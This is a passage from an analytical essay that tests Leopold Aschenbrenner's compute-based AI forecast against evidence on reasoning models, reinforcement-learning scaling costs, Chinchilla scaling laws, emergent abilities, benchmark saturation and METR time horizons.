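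To estimate how much models might gain from longer thinking, he uses a study of Hex, a board game in which two players compete to connect opposite sides of the board. In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) trained about 200 models to play Hex using AlphaZero, DeepMind's method for learning a game through self-play. A neural network suggests moves, and a search program explores where they lead. Jones varied both the training compute and the number of positions searched before each move. On a 9×9 board, ten times more training compute allowed the program to play equally well with about a fifteenth of the search. This means that 1.2 OOMs of thinking, in the form of search, replace 1 OOM of training.

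If the same held for language models, 4 more OOMs of thinking would help as much as 4 / 1.2 = 3.3 more OOMs of training. Aschenbrenner rounds this to 3 and compares it to the jump from GPT-3 to GPT-4. The comparison holds only for effective compute, since physical compute rose by just 1.8 OOMs between those models.

The rate may not carry over, for several reasons. Jones tested searches of between 1 and 512 positions, a range of 2.7 OOMs, and Aschenbrenner extends the result to 4 OOMs. Within the tested range, each model's strength followed an S-shaped curve as its search grew, so the benefit eventually levelled off. Hex also has exact rules, so the program can compute exactly where each move leads and whether it wins, while someone designing software or an experiment can't be that certain. And AlphaZero searches during training as well as in play, so its network learns to work with a search,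 while the chatbots of 2024 had no comparable training.

Jones wanted to know whether the results would hold in other games. *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (2022) found that playing strength also rises steadily with training compute in Connect Four and Pentago, but it didn't measure the trade-off between training and thinking time.

AlphaCode offers a better comparison, because it is a language model. Its developers had it write many candidate programs for each problem and discarded those that failed the problem's example tests. A model with 300 million parameters and a million attempts beat a model with 9 billion parameters and a thousand attempts, although the larger model used about 100 times as much training compute. So 3 OOMs of extra attempts made up for at least 2 OOMs of training compute, and at that rate 4 OOMs would make up for about 2.7 OOMs. This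 is close to Aschenbrenner's figure, but it comes from a task in which a computer can reject most of the wrong answers.

### Reasoning models

In September 2024, three months after Aschenbrenner's essay, OpenAI introduced o1, the first of what it calls reasoning models. Aschenbrenner had guessed that "a small amount of RL" might teach models to check their work and plan, which turned out to be roughly right.

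The training needs problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics with a known solution or code with tests. The model writes out its reasoning and an answer, usually many times for each problem. A program checks the answers, and the model is adjusted to make the kind of reasoning that led to correct ones more likely. The reward can therefore come from whether the answer is right, whereas in InstructGPT it came from a model that predicted what people would like. Models trained this way learn to try another approach when one fails, and they can make use of much longer reasoning.

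Anson Ho and Arden Berg estimated the value of this change in Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (August 2025). They fitted an S-shaped curve to the scores and pre-training compute of OpenAI's ordinary GPT models, and used it to calculate how much pre-training compute GPT-4o, probably o1's base model, would have needed to match o1. On GPQA Diamond, the set of graduate-level science questions, it would have needed about 9 times as much. For other pairs of models and two mathematics tests, the gain ranged from 1x to 100x, with a central estimate of about 10x. The reasoning models had probably used less than 20 per cent more training compute than their base models.

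Two of the assumptions are shaky. Ho and Berg don't know for certain which base model each reasoning model came from, so they assume, for example, that Claude 3.7 Sonnet is Claude 3.5 Sonnet plus reasoning training. Their curve also leaves out other improvements in methods, which they think may lead them to underestimate the gain.

A gain of 10x is 1 OOM, or two years of Aschenbrenner's trend in algorithmic efficiency. That is large for a single innovation, but much smaller than the 3 OOMs he drew from Hex. Part of the reason is that thinking time increased by much less than 10,000x. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote 10 to 20 times as many tokens with extended thinking as without it. Ho and Berg attribute about half the gain, on a logarithmic scale, to this extra thinking and the rest to training. So 1–1.3 OOMs of extra thinking had the same effect as about half an OOM of pre-training. At that rate,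 4 OOMs of thinking would equal 1.5–2 OOMs of pre-training, about half of what the Hex results imply. This is only a rough check because the range around the 10x estimate is so wide, but it uses the kind of model that the forecast concerns.

The gains also depend on the task. About a tenth of the benchmarks that Ho and Berg examined showed essentially no improvement. Scores barely rose on GeoBench, a test of identifying where a photograph was taken, or on a test of creative writing. They rose most in mathematics, perhaps because its answers are easy to check. Standard benchmarks contain a high proportion of such questions, so an average over benchmarks probably overstates how much reasoning training helps with ordinary work.

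### How expensive the gains are

Toby Ord, of the University of Oxford, argued in October 2025 that this way of improving models is close to its limit. His *How Well Does RL Scale?* starts from two charts OpenAI published with o1, which plot the model's score on the AIME, a mathematics contest, against reinforcement learning compute and against thinking time. A hundred times more thinking time raised the score from about 20 to 80 per cent, while a hundred times more reinforcement learning compute raised it only from about 33 to 66 per cent.

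The second line is about half as steep, so reinforcement learning needs about twice as many OOMs as thinking time for the same improvement. Ord concludes that 100x more thinking helps as much as 10,000x more reinforcement learning. OpenAI's later chart for o3 fits this, as 4 OOMs of reinforcement learning raised the score from about 26 to 88 per cent.

To compare this with the GPT series, he adds an estimate that 100x more pre-training is worth about 1,000x more thinking. The exchange rates are then

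2 OOMs of pre-training ≈ 3 OOMs of thinking ≈ 6 OOMs of reinforcement learning

Ord estimates that a step like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 would take a million times more reinforcement learning, the square of the 1,000 times more thinking he says it would take. He cites Jones for the 1,000, but Jones's rate implies 15², or 225. Squaring 225 gives about 50,000 times more reinforcement learning, a twentieth of Ord's figure.

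Reinforcement learning is inefficient because it provides little feedback. In pre-training, the model gets a correction for every token, whereas in reinforcement learning it may write thousands of tokens and learn only whether the final answer was right. Ord estimates that the model gets less than a ten-thousandth as much information per FLOP from reinforcement learning as from pre-training.

At first, scaling up reinforcement learning added little to the total compute of a training run, because developers started from such a small amount. If reinforcement learning uses r times as much compute as pre-training, the full training run uses 1 + r times as much as pre-training alone. Raising r from 0.01 to 0.1 increases the total from 1.01 to 1.1, or only 9 per cent. Raising r from 1 to 10 increases the total from 2 to 11, a factor of 5.5. A chart from the launch of Grok 4 suggests that xAI had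 already reached r = 1 in July 2025. From there, another million-fold increase in reinforcement learning compute would multiply the total by about 500,000. Even a 50,000-fold increase would multiply it by about 25,000, which is far out of reach.

Ord expected OpenAI, Google and Anthropic to reach that point soon. His October essay allows for one more tenfold increase before the cheap gains end, and the version he released a month later, *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (2025), allows for a tenfold or hundredfold increase. He thinks developers will then have to rely on longer thinking, which costs money each time someone uses the model and gives it more time without making it more intelligent.

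Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts much of this but disputes the size of both problems. The cost of reaching a given level of ability falls by very roughly 5–10x a year. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed 43 million tokens to score about 27 per cent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. In December, GPT-5.2 needed 5 million. Its tokens cost more, so the total price fell only about threefold in eight months, or about 5x a year. The reply concedes that small models trained to imitate large ones can be brittle, and that benchmarks may overstate their ability.

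Falling prices matter a great deal to people waiting to use an existing ability, but they support Aschenbrenner's forecast less, because it concerns the best models of 2027 at the time they appear. For those models, it is more useful to compare costs with human wages. *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, by the AI safety non-profit Redwood Research, makes this point. A model may use more compute because it thinks longer about the same problem, or because it has taken on a bigger job, for which a person would also charge more. In a separate analysis, Redwood Research estimates that running leading models costs roughly 3 per cent as much as human labour on tasks the models complete half the time, and finds that this share hasn't risen as the tasks have grown longer. Such models would be cheap even if they failed several times for each success.

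Epoch AI also objects that Ord draws slopes from a handful of points on charts whose compute scales OpenAI had left unlabelled. Ord's later version partly answers this with a labelled copy of the o1 charts, which confirms that each covers a 100-fold range of compute. He still has few data points, though, and all of his training curves come from one company and one kind of mathematics test.

Better training methods could also change the slope. Epoch points to a recent study of scaling laws for reinforcement learning in which scores rose more than twice as steeply under an improved method as under GRPO, a common one. The study used far less compute than o1 or o3, so its results may not hold at their scale. If the slope did double, a GPT-sized step would take a thousand times more reinforcement learning, instead of Ord's figure of a million. For a developer already at r = 1, that would still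 multiply total training compute by about 500, while scaling up pre-training by 100x would multiply it by about 50. On these figures, reinforcement learning would still be the route that needs more compute, as long as there is enough text for pre-training.

Both sides' exchange rates apply only to problems that a model could solve if it thought for longer. Epoch notes that reinforcement learning also lets models do tasks they couldn't have done before however long they thought, including many of METR's. Much of the recent effort has gone into teaching such new skills, and a curve for contest mathematics is little help in predicting how fast models can learn them.

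### One-off gains or a trend

Some unhobblings can happen only once. A company that has turned a text predictor into an assistant can't get that gain again. Davidson and colleagues suspect the same is true of simple ways to choose among several answers, such as taking the most common one. Aschenbrenner, too, thinks unhobblings are "likely finite".

Other techniques have kept improving. Researchers extended chain of thought with planning steps and follow-up questions, then trained models on their own successful reasoning. A newer generation of agent software outperformed the previous one. Larger models often benefit more from these techniques, and small versions of Toolformer struggled to learn to use their tools. Further scaling may therefore make new unhobblings possible. Epoch AI's overall index of model ability has also risen faster since around the time reasoning models appeared.

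That record makes it reasonable to expect more gains, but it doesn't show how fast they will come. Aschenbrenner can extrapolate physical compute from more than a decade of training runs, but his evidence for unhobbling is a list of separate successes, each measured on different tasks. Davidson and colleagues proposed in 2023 that someone track the combined gain from the best available techniques from year to year, but nobody has done it. The growth in reinforcement learning is the closest thing to a measured trend, and it was large mostly because it started near zero.

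### Counting the same gain twice

Aschenbrenner avoids the most obvious double count because he takes his efficiency trend mainly from studies of image classifiers and base language models, and leaves unhobbling out of his totals. Someone updating those totals with newer figures could easily count post-training gains twice. For example, MIRI's rate of 16x to 60x a year already includes post-training. At 16x a year, efficiency rises by 2.4 OOMs in two years. If 1 OOM of that came from reasoning models, 1.4 remain, or about 5x a year. Adding 10x for reasoning on top of MIRI's rate would count the same gain again.

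Thinking time also makes efficiency gains harder to measure, because it can substitute for training compute, as a participant in the online discussion of MIRI's estimate suggested. If a model matches an older one with a tenth of the training compute but uses twenty times as many tokens per answer, some of the compute has moved from training to use, so not all of the tenfold reduction is an efficiency gain.

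Reinforcement learning can also be counted as physical compute. If a forecaster then adds a separate allowance for better reasoning, part of that allowance is counted twice. The overlap was small for o1, since 20 per cent more training compute is less than 0.1 OOM. But a developer that uses as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pre-training doubles its physical compute, which adds 0.3 OOM.

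Base models have become hard to distinguish from unhobbled ones. DeepSeek built its reasoning model R1 on V3, but Ho and Berg point out that DeepSeek had partly trained V3 on the outputs of an earlier version of R1. Comparing V3 with R1 would therefore understate the gain from reasoning training, and a study of base models would attribute some of that gain to better pre-training.

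## From effective compute to capability

Aschenbrenner's second premise is that models get reliably better with each OOM of effective compute. His conclusion depends on a stronger claim, that five OOMs on top of GPT-4 will bring as big an improvement as five OOMs on top of GPT-2 did. More compute lowers a model's loss, and a lower loss makes the model better at tasks. Researchers understand the first effect much better than the second.

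### How fast the loss falls

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, the DeepMind paper that introduced Chinchilla, trained over 400 models and fitted this formula to their losses:

L = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

N is again the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The reducible loss is everything above 1.69.

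With the best split of a compute budget C, parameters grow as C^0.45 and tokens as C^0.55. The error from limited size then falls as C^(−0.45 × 0.34) and the error from limited text as C^(−0.55 × 0.28). Both exponents come to about −0.154, so

reducible loss ∝ C^(−0.154)

Each OOM removes about 30 per cent of the remaining reducible loss. The first five OOMs therefore cut it to 17 per cent of its original amount, and the next five cut it from 17 to 3 per cent. The second reduction is about a sixth as large as the first in absolute terms, but both remove 83 per cent of the reducible loss present at the start of each scaleup.

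The formula gives a loss of 2.27 for a model trained with GPT-2's 1.9 × 10²¹ FLOP and the ideal split between parameters and text. The loss falls to 1.79 after five OOMs of scaling and to 1.71 after ten. The corresponding perplexities are 9.7, 6.0 and 5.5, meaning the model is as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among that many equally likely options.

Ho and colleagues define effective compute by loss, so the same arithmetic applies to it. Five OOMs of effective compute lower the loss by the same amount whether they come from chips or methods.

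The exponent itself is uncertain. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of DeepMind's data points from a published chart and found that DeepMind's formula fitted them badly. DeepMind had also reported a margin of error so narrow that it would have taken about 600,000 training runs to justify, when the team had probably done fewer than 500. Its fitting program had stopped too early. *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (2026) confirms from another chart in DeepMind's paper that the margin should be more than forty times wider, though the main finding, that parameters and text should grow together, still holds.

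The corrected exponents are 0.348 for parameters and 0.366 for text, which give an exponent of 0.178 for compute. The table compares this with the original compute exponent and with the 0.093 that Gundlach and colleagues measured for small modern Transformers.

| Fit | Exponent for compute | Reducible loss left after 5 OOMs | After 10 OOMs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 0.154 | 17% | 2.9% |
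| Besiroglu and colleagues | 0.178 | 13% | 1.6% |
| Gundlach and colleagues, small Transformers | 0.093 | 34% | 12% |

For any such curve, if the first five OOMs leave a given fraction of the loss, the next five remove that fraction of what the first five removed. With an exponent of 0.093, the next five OOMs would remove a third as much loss as the first five, and with 0.178 only about an eighth.

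Ten OOMs is also a long way to extend a curve. In one of their main experiments, Hoffmann and colleagues used compute budgets from 6 × 10¹⁸ to 3 × 10²¹ FLOP, and ten OOMs above GPT-2 is almost ten OOMs above the largest of those. The lines they fitted to their smallest and largest runs differed slightly, a problem they left for later work. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) found that the formula fits DeepMind's data well overall, but predicts large runs less accurately the smaller the runs used to fit it. The irreducible loss is also uncertain, since Besiroglu and colleagues estimate it at 1.82, which is higher than the total loss of 1.79 that the original formula predicts after five OOMs.

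### What counts as the same jump

Even if the formula were exactly right, the relative size of the two jumps would depend on how they are measured. The second jump would be a sixth the size of the first by the amount of error removed, but equal to it by the proportion removed. It is also easy to construct a case in which the second jump is larger.

If a task consists of steps that must all go right, and the chance of failing at each step falls in proportion to the reducible loss, a second scaleup of the same size adds more steps than the first. A model that fails at 10 per cent of steps has an even chance of completing about 7 in a row. Five OOMs of effective compute cut the failure rate to 1.7 per cent and raise that number to about 40, a gain of 33. Five more cut the failure rate to 0.3 per cent and raise the number to about 240, a gain of about 200.

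Nobody has shown that failure rates follow the loss like this, and a competent worker can notice and fix a mistake. But in this example, progress on long tasks would accelerate even as improvements in loss got smaller. METR's time horizon, the length of task a model completes half the time, measures ability in much the same way as the example does.

The formula relates compute only to prediction error, so it gives no reason to prefer one of these scales. Aschenbrenner picks one by intuition with his schooling analogy. His choice may be sensible, but the scale's equal steps come from the analogy, not the scaling laws.

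### Abilities that appear suddenly

Loss is not a simple guide to task performance, because some abilities don't improve along with it. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) collected examples in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*. They call an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't, so that nobody could have predicted it by extending the smaller models' scores. Typically, models do no better than guessing over several OOMs of compute and then improve sharply.

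| Ability | Training compute at which it appeared (FLOP) | Model family |
|---|---|---|
| Adding 8-digit numbers, with the working written out | 9 × 10¹⁹ | LaMDA |
| Adding and subtracting 3-digit numbers | 2.3 × 10²² | GPT-3 |
| Benefiting from chain of thought on word problems | 1.3 × 10²³ | LaMDA |
| Beating chance on the MMLU exam questions | 3.1 × 10²³ | GPT-3 |
| Beating chance on Word in Context | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | PaLM |

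GPT-2's compute is below all but the first of these thresholds, and GPT-4's is above them all. The jump between the two models may have looked large partly because many abilities that people notice happened to appear in that range. If so, the size of the next jump depends on how many useful abilities appear in the next five OOMs, and we can't infer that from the loss curve.

The thresholds are not fixed. LaMDA needed about four times as much compute as GPT-3 before it could do three-digit arithmetic, and Wei and colleagues expect better training data to lower the thresholds. Some kinds of unhobbling have thresholds too. In one study that Wei and colleagues cite, teaching models to follow instructions hurt the performance of those trained with up to 7 × 10²¹ FLOP and improved it only at about 10²³ FLOP.

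Experts can misjudge a benchmark on which scores stay flat as models grow. On Word in Context, which tests whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, GPT-3 did no better than chance with a single example in the prompt. Brown and colleagues suspected that GPT-3's design was the cause and suggested trying a model that reads text in both directions. Google later used about eight times as much compute to train PaLM, which has the same basic design as GPT-3, and PaLM beat chance. The flat scores were weak evidence that scaling had failed, and they were no evidence that it would soon succeed.

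### Does the scoring create the jump?

Wei and colleagues also measured the loss on the correct answers for six of the tasks where scores had jumped suddenly. The loss fell as models grew, even among small models that scored no better than guessing. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that this is usual and that the suddenness comes from how researchers score the answers.

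Their explanation uses simple arithmetic. If a model gets each token right with probability p, and the errors are independent, it gets an answer of n tokens entirely right with probability

p^n

The same improvement in a model can look sudden or gradual depending on how it is measured. If a sum has a five-digit answer and each digit is a token, a model that gets half its digits right gets the whole answer right 3 per cent of the time. At 80 per cent per digit it succeeds 33 per cent of the time, and at 95 per cent it succeeds 77 per cent of the time. The average number of wrong digits falls more gradually, from 2.5 to 1 to 0.25.

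Schaeffer and colleagues tested this on GPT-3 models doing multiplication and addition. When they counted wrong digits instead of wrong answers, the jump disappeared. When they kept the strict scoring but asked many more questions, the small models did slightly better than chance, as the arithmetic implies. They also found that more than 92 per cent of the claims of emergence on BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests, relied on one of two all-or-nothing scores, multiple choice or an exact match with the expected answer.

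Smooth improvement is easier to forecast than a sudden jump, but people often care about all-or-nothing scores. Someone who needs the correct sum can't use an answer with four correct digits out of five. An ability can therefore improve smoothly by one measure, such as the share of correct digits, and still become useful suddenly.

There is also evidence that some thresholds don't depend on the scoring. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tested models at different points in pre-training on MMLU and C-Eval, two sets of exam questions. It measured accuracy, the probability given to the right answer, and the Brier score, which is based on the squared error in the probabilities. All three began to improve only once the pre-training loss had dropped below a certain level. This weakens the claim that emergence is just a scoring effect, but it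 supports using loss as a guide to when improvement begins.

Multiple-choice scores are also hard to predict because they depend on how a model spreads its probability over the wrong answers as well as on how much it gives the right one, according to *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024). A model that gives the right answer 30 per cent scores a point if the wrong answers get 25, 25 and 20 per cent, but nothing if one of them gets 40. To predict the score, a forecaster has to know how both the probability of the right answer and the spread over the wrong ones change with scale.

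*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical treatment of deep learning, proposes a stricter test for claims of emergence. A sudden change should still appear when researchers change the metric or the prompt, and when they analyze easy and hard questions separately, because mixing them can create an apparent threshold. The strongest evidence would be that large models solve the task by a different internal mechanism from small ones. Few of the examples from 2022 came with such evidence.

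### Predicting scores in advance

OpenAI's forecast of GPT-4's coding ability, which Aschenbrenner cites, is one of the better results for his side. Using models with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute, OpenAI predicted its success on part of HumanEval, a set of short Python problems. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* gives the relationship as

−(average of log pass rate) = α × C^(−k)

where the average runs over the problems, and α and k are constants fitted to the smaller models. On a graph with logarithms on both axes, this is a straight line.

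A straight line here can still mean unequal gains in pass rate. Suppose the left-hand side starts at 3 and halves with each equal step along the compute axis. If the problems are all equally hard, the pass rate goes from 5 per cent to 22, 47, 69 and 83. The gain per step grows from 17 percentage points to 25, then shrinks to 14. A forecaster can therefore use the formula to predict a score, but can't assume that every OOM adds the same amount to the pass rate.

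The forecast covered three orders of magnitude, one kind of task and only some of the problems. OpenAI also notes that performance on individual problems sometimes gets worse with scale, so the trend applies to average performance.

In 2023 an outside forecaster ran a broader test. He had fitted S-shaped curves to the scores of GPT-3 and PaLM on more than twenty benchmarks, with estimated reducible loss on the horizontal axis, but OpenAI had published comparable GPT-4 results for only four. GPT-4 scored above the curve on school science questions, below it on a test of pronouns and on one of reading and arithmetic, and about as expected on everyday common sense. On average it matched the forecast. That might be slightly disappointing, because the forecast did not account for better methods or fine-tuning. The forecast's success is encouraging but modest, because GPT-4 had only about eight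 times PaLM's compute and scores on some of the tests were close to the maximum.

*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study that had reported dependable scaling. Scores on only 18 of the tasks (39 per cent) closely followed a straight line after a simple transformation of the loss. On the rest, scores were noisy, showed no trend, got worse with scale, went up and down, or jumped upwards in a way that is hard to extrapolate.

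A sudden leap also counts as irregular, so the 61 per cent figure isn't the share of tasks on which models failed to improve. Some of the irregularity may also come from the experiments. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, showed no trend in one group of models because their losses were too similar, but a trend appeared across a wider range of losses. CommonsenseQA scores rose and fell in one study and followed a clean curve in another, which used different models and a different number of answer choices. Lourie and colleagues think better experimental practice might make these forecasts more reliable.

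They also found that models with the same pre-training loss tend to do equally well on tasks, even when they differ in size or in how much text they were trained on. This finding matters more for effective compute because Aschenbrenner's argument depends on it. But it doesn't hold when the training text differs. In one comparison, models trained on two web datasets, C4 and RedPajama, scored the same on a common-sense test for a given loss when the researchers measured loss on web text. When they measured it on code, the C4 models seemed to get much better scores for a given loss. On a test of conversational question answering, changing the text used to measure loss reversed which dataset looked better.

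Two models can therefore have the same effective compute by one measure but different abilities. This is a serious problem for predicting how much a gain in effective compute will improve performance at a particular job, because better data probably accounts for much of the recent progress.

### The objection that scaling laws predict only prediction error

Critics of forecasts like Aschenbrenner's argued in 2024 that scaling laws describe only how well a model predicts the next word. Users care much more about new abilities, they said, and no law governs when those appear. Scale had brought new abilities so far, but the critics saw no regularity that would justify expecting this to continue indefinitely. They also suspected that language models mostly learn tasks already in their training data. If so, more text would stop helping once it contained no new kinds of task.

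They added that a trend line doesn't show when the trend will end. Computer chip clock speeds rose for decades and then levelled off in the 2000s, and passenger aircraft speeds levelled off in the 1970s. In both cases, manufacturers decided that going faster was no longer worth the cost.

Aschenbrenner answers this kind of objection in his notes to Situational Awareness. Besides OpenAI's coding forecast, he cites Schaeffer and colleagues for the view that one can almost always find a consistent trend with the right metric. He also points out that people noticed larger models were more capable before anyone drew scaling curves, so the case for scaling never depended on those curves alone.

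He is right that prediction error is not the only evidence. Average performance on broad tests has risen with scale, and OpenAI predicted a practical skill in advance. But "almost always" is too strong, because Lourie and colleagues found a close fit for only 39 per cent of tasks. Finding a smooth metric after the results are in is also weaker evidence than naming one beforehand, because a forecaster who can choose the metric afterwards can make nearly any history look predictable.

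The critics are right that scaling laws don't predict which abilities will appear or when. They accept that a smooth metric would make abilities predictable, but they think such metrics are hard to find for tasks that combine several skills, as most research and engineering tasks do. Their argument is a weaker reason to expect progress to stop, because if nobody can predict new abilities from the loss, nobody can rule them out from it either. On the Word in Context benchmark, pessimism based on flat performance proved wrong. Models have also improved a great deal since 2024, though much of that came from reasoning training, so it is weak evidence of what larger pre-training runs alone would have achieved.

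### Logarithmic returns

Even if each OOM does bring the same improvement, every step costs ten times as much as the last. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has described a model's intelligence as roughly the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it. If ability is A and effective compute is C, then

A = k × log₁₀(C)

where k is the gain in ability from each OOM. Going from 1 unit of compute to 10 adds k, and so does going from 1,000 to 10,000, although the second step takes a thousand times as much extra compute.

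Ord finds this much less impressive than the smooth graphs suggest. His Forethought essay *The Scaling Paradox* starts from OpenAI's 2020 scaling-law graphs, on which the loss seems to fall steadily. He considers this deceptive because the axes are logarithmic and the slopes are shallow. He told 80,000 Hours in an interview that halving the remaining error takes a million times as much compute, and that developers have done it once and could perhaps do it again, but after that "probably it's game over".

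Hoffmann and colleagues' formula implies that halving the reducible loss takes only about 90 times as much compute. Ord's figure differs so much because his curves describe the whole loss, without subtracting an irreducible part. Halving the whole loss is also a bigger improvement than it sounds, because loss is the logarithm of perplexity. It would reduce a choice between 100 equally likely tokens to a choice between 10. If Hoffmann and colleagues are right that the irreducible loss is 1.69, a model with a loss of 2.27 could never halve it, because half of 2.27 is about 1.14.

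Oddly, Ord's figure supports Aschenbrenner's comparison better than the Chinchilla formula does. If the loss halves with every million-fold increase in compute, the exponent is about 0.05. Five OOMs would then leave 56 per cent of the loss, and the next five would remove 56 per cent as much as the first five did. The returns are poor at every stage, but they decline more slowly than under the Chinchilla formula.

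Poor returns per unit of compute can still produce steady progress over time. Aschenbrenner's trends have effective compute growing tenfold each year. After t years it is C₀ × 10^t, where C₀ is the starting amount, and so

A = k × log₁₀(C₀) + k × t

Ability rises by a constant k every year because exponential growth in the inputs cancels the logarithm. Someone watching new models come out would see no sign of diminishing returns, even though each equal gain in ability would cost more than the last.

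If better methods supply half the growth in effective compute, as Aschenbrenner assumes, physical compute has to rise only about 3.2-fold a year, or roughly 300-fold for five OOMs of effective compute. That is still a huge increase, and progress would slow quickly if physical compute stopped growing exponentially. If methods did not improve and a company each year added as many chips as it had at the start, its compute would grow by 100 per cent (0.30 OOM) in the first year, 50 per cent (0.18 OOM) in the second and 33 per cent (0.12 OOM) in the third. By the third year the models would be improving at less than half the first year's rate.

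## Comparing the GPT-2 to GPT-4 jump with progress since

To judge whether progress since GPT-4 has matched the jump from GPT-2 to GPT-4, we need some measure of that jump. Aschenbrenner uses school ages, comparing GPT-2 to a preschooler, GPT-3 to an elementary-school pupil and GPT-4 to a smart high-schooler. He expects "another preschooler-to-high-schooler-sized qualitative jump by 2027".

### School years as a unit

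Comparing GPT-2 to a preschooler and GPT-4 to a high-schooler conveys how broad the improvement was. GPT-4 was better than GPT-2 at almost everything people tried, much as a high-schooler is better than a preschooler at almost everything schools teach.

But school years don't all add the same amount of ability. Thirteen years separate a 4-year-old from a 17-year-old, and another thirteen separate the 17-year-old from a 30-year-old, about the age at which many people finish training as researchers. The equal spacing fits the forecast, but a child learns to read, count and argue in the first period, while an adult mostly gains specialised knowledge and experience in the second. We have no reason to think the two periods would be equally hard for a machine. Aschenbrenner plots the school stages against OOMs of effective compute, but that spaces them by input and doesn't show how much ability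 each one adds.

GPT-4's place on the scale also depends on the skill being tested. It passed a simulated bar exam but did badly on a mathematics contest for school pupils. One reader of the essay thought that "smart high-schooler" might overstate GPT-4's long-term planning by five OOMs. Lawfare, a site on law and national security, calls the comparison the argument's first leap of faith, because the rest of the forecast starts from it.

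Boaz Barak's *Injecting some numbers into the AGI debate* (2022) uses school grades to forecast much slower progress. Barak, a computer scientist, thought a machine at the level of a sixth-grader was more likely to become a seventh-grader within a year than the Einstein that some people expected, because scores on many tests rise with the logarithm of a model's size. On one group of BIG-bench tasks, each tenfold increase in parameters had added only about 4 points out of 100, although Google's PaLM models were improving faster.

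Going from preschool to the end of high school in four years is about three grades a year. At Barak's rate of one grade a year, a model in eleventh grade in March 2023 would be in its last year of college at the end of 2027. The forecasts differ by a factor of about three in how fast ability rises, and we can't tell from school grades which is right.

### Tests that don't last

Comparing old and new models on the same tests instead is difficult because few tests stay useful for long enough. Epoch AI finds that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, meaning that the best models get close to full marks and the test no longer separates them. The step from GPT-2 to GPT-4 alone took four years.

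On MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, GPT-3 scored 44 per cent and GPT-4 scored 86 per cent. After that 42-point rise, later models could gain at most 14 points. Scores on HumanEval, a set of short Python problems, have also approached the maximum. GPT-3 solved none of the problems, GPT-4 solved 67 per cent and GPT-5 solved 93.4 per cent.

Measured by mistakes instead of points, the improvement since GPT-4 is smaller than the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 on MMLU, but larger on HumanEval. On MMLU, GPT-4 made a quarter as many mistakes as GPT-3, and OpenAI's o3, which Epoch AI lists at 93 per cent, made half as many as GPT-4. On HumanEval, GPT-4 failed a third as many problems as GPT-3, and GPT-5 failed a fifth as many as GPT-4. When a model scores near the top of a test, faulty questions can account for many of its remaining mistakes. Epoch AI puts the error rate in the first version of FrontierMath,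 its own set of hard mathematics problems, at 40 per cent or more.

Harder tests have the opposite problem. GPT-4 Turbo, from late 2023, solved 2.8 per cent of SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real programming problems, and GPT-5 solved 65 per cent. But GPT-2 could hardly have solved any of them, so the test can't measure the jump from GPT-2 to GPT-4.

### The argument over GPT-5

The shortage of common tests contributed to a public dispute in August 2025 over whether AI progress was slowing. *New Scientist* reported that GPT-5's modest gains suggested it was, the *New Yorker* asked what would happen if AI didn't get much better, and the *Financial Times* asked whether it was hitting a wall. When the newsletter Obsolete asked the *New Scientist* reporter which benchmarks showed a smaller leap than the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4, he named MMLU and HumanEval.

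Obsolete's reply, *No, AI Progress is Not Grinding to a Halt*, argues that critics compared GPT-5 with rivals a few months old but remembered GPT-4 as an advance on much older technology. GPT-4's time horizon, as measured by METR, was nine times that of GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT. GPT-5's was only 1.5 times that of o3, which OpenAI had released four months earlier. The leap would have looked more impressive if OpenAI had given the name GPT-5 to o3, which it had announced in December 2024.

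Comparing whole generations is fairer. Epoch AI calculated that the time horizon grew 36x from GPT-3 to GPT-4 and 25x from GPT-4 to GPT-5. The first step took 34 months and the second 29, so the horizon grew by about 11 per cent a month in the first and 12 per cent in the second. Obsolete treats multiples similar to Epoch's as a sign of a relative slowdown, but they don't account for the second step being shorter. Epoch also compared benchmark scores, but it chose tests that were popular in each period and that the earlier model had struggled with, so both steps were likely to look large.

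GPT-5 was not a clean test of scaling, because it probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5. The results from larger models were a bigger problem for Aschenbrenner's argument. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) noted that several training runs had been much bigger than GPT-4's without producing a very large jump. He had seen a reasonable case for models reaching an eight-hour time horizon by August 2025, but GPT-5 reached only a little over two hours. Even so, he thought the horizon had grown perhaps 50 per cent faster in 2025 than in earlier years.

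Competition also breaks progress into smaller steps. GPT-4 led Epoch AI's overall index for about a year, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*. The lead then changed hands 17 times, and the typical leader lasted about seven weeks. Users who upgrade every few months may never notice a jump, even if the total progress is large.

### How METR measures time horizons

A test of single answers may not show whether a model can finish a job. Boaz Barak pointed out that a model that is right 95 per cent of the time can still go wrong in a conversation of more than 20 steps.

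METR therefore grades tasks by how long they take people. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that it hires professionals with an average of about five years' experience, gives them much the same instructions and tools as the model, and takes the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed. It then runs the model six times on each task and fits an S-shaped curve to the results. The curve has the form

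chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where t is the human time for a task, h is the model's 50 per cent horizon, and β controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one in two.

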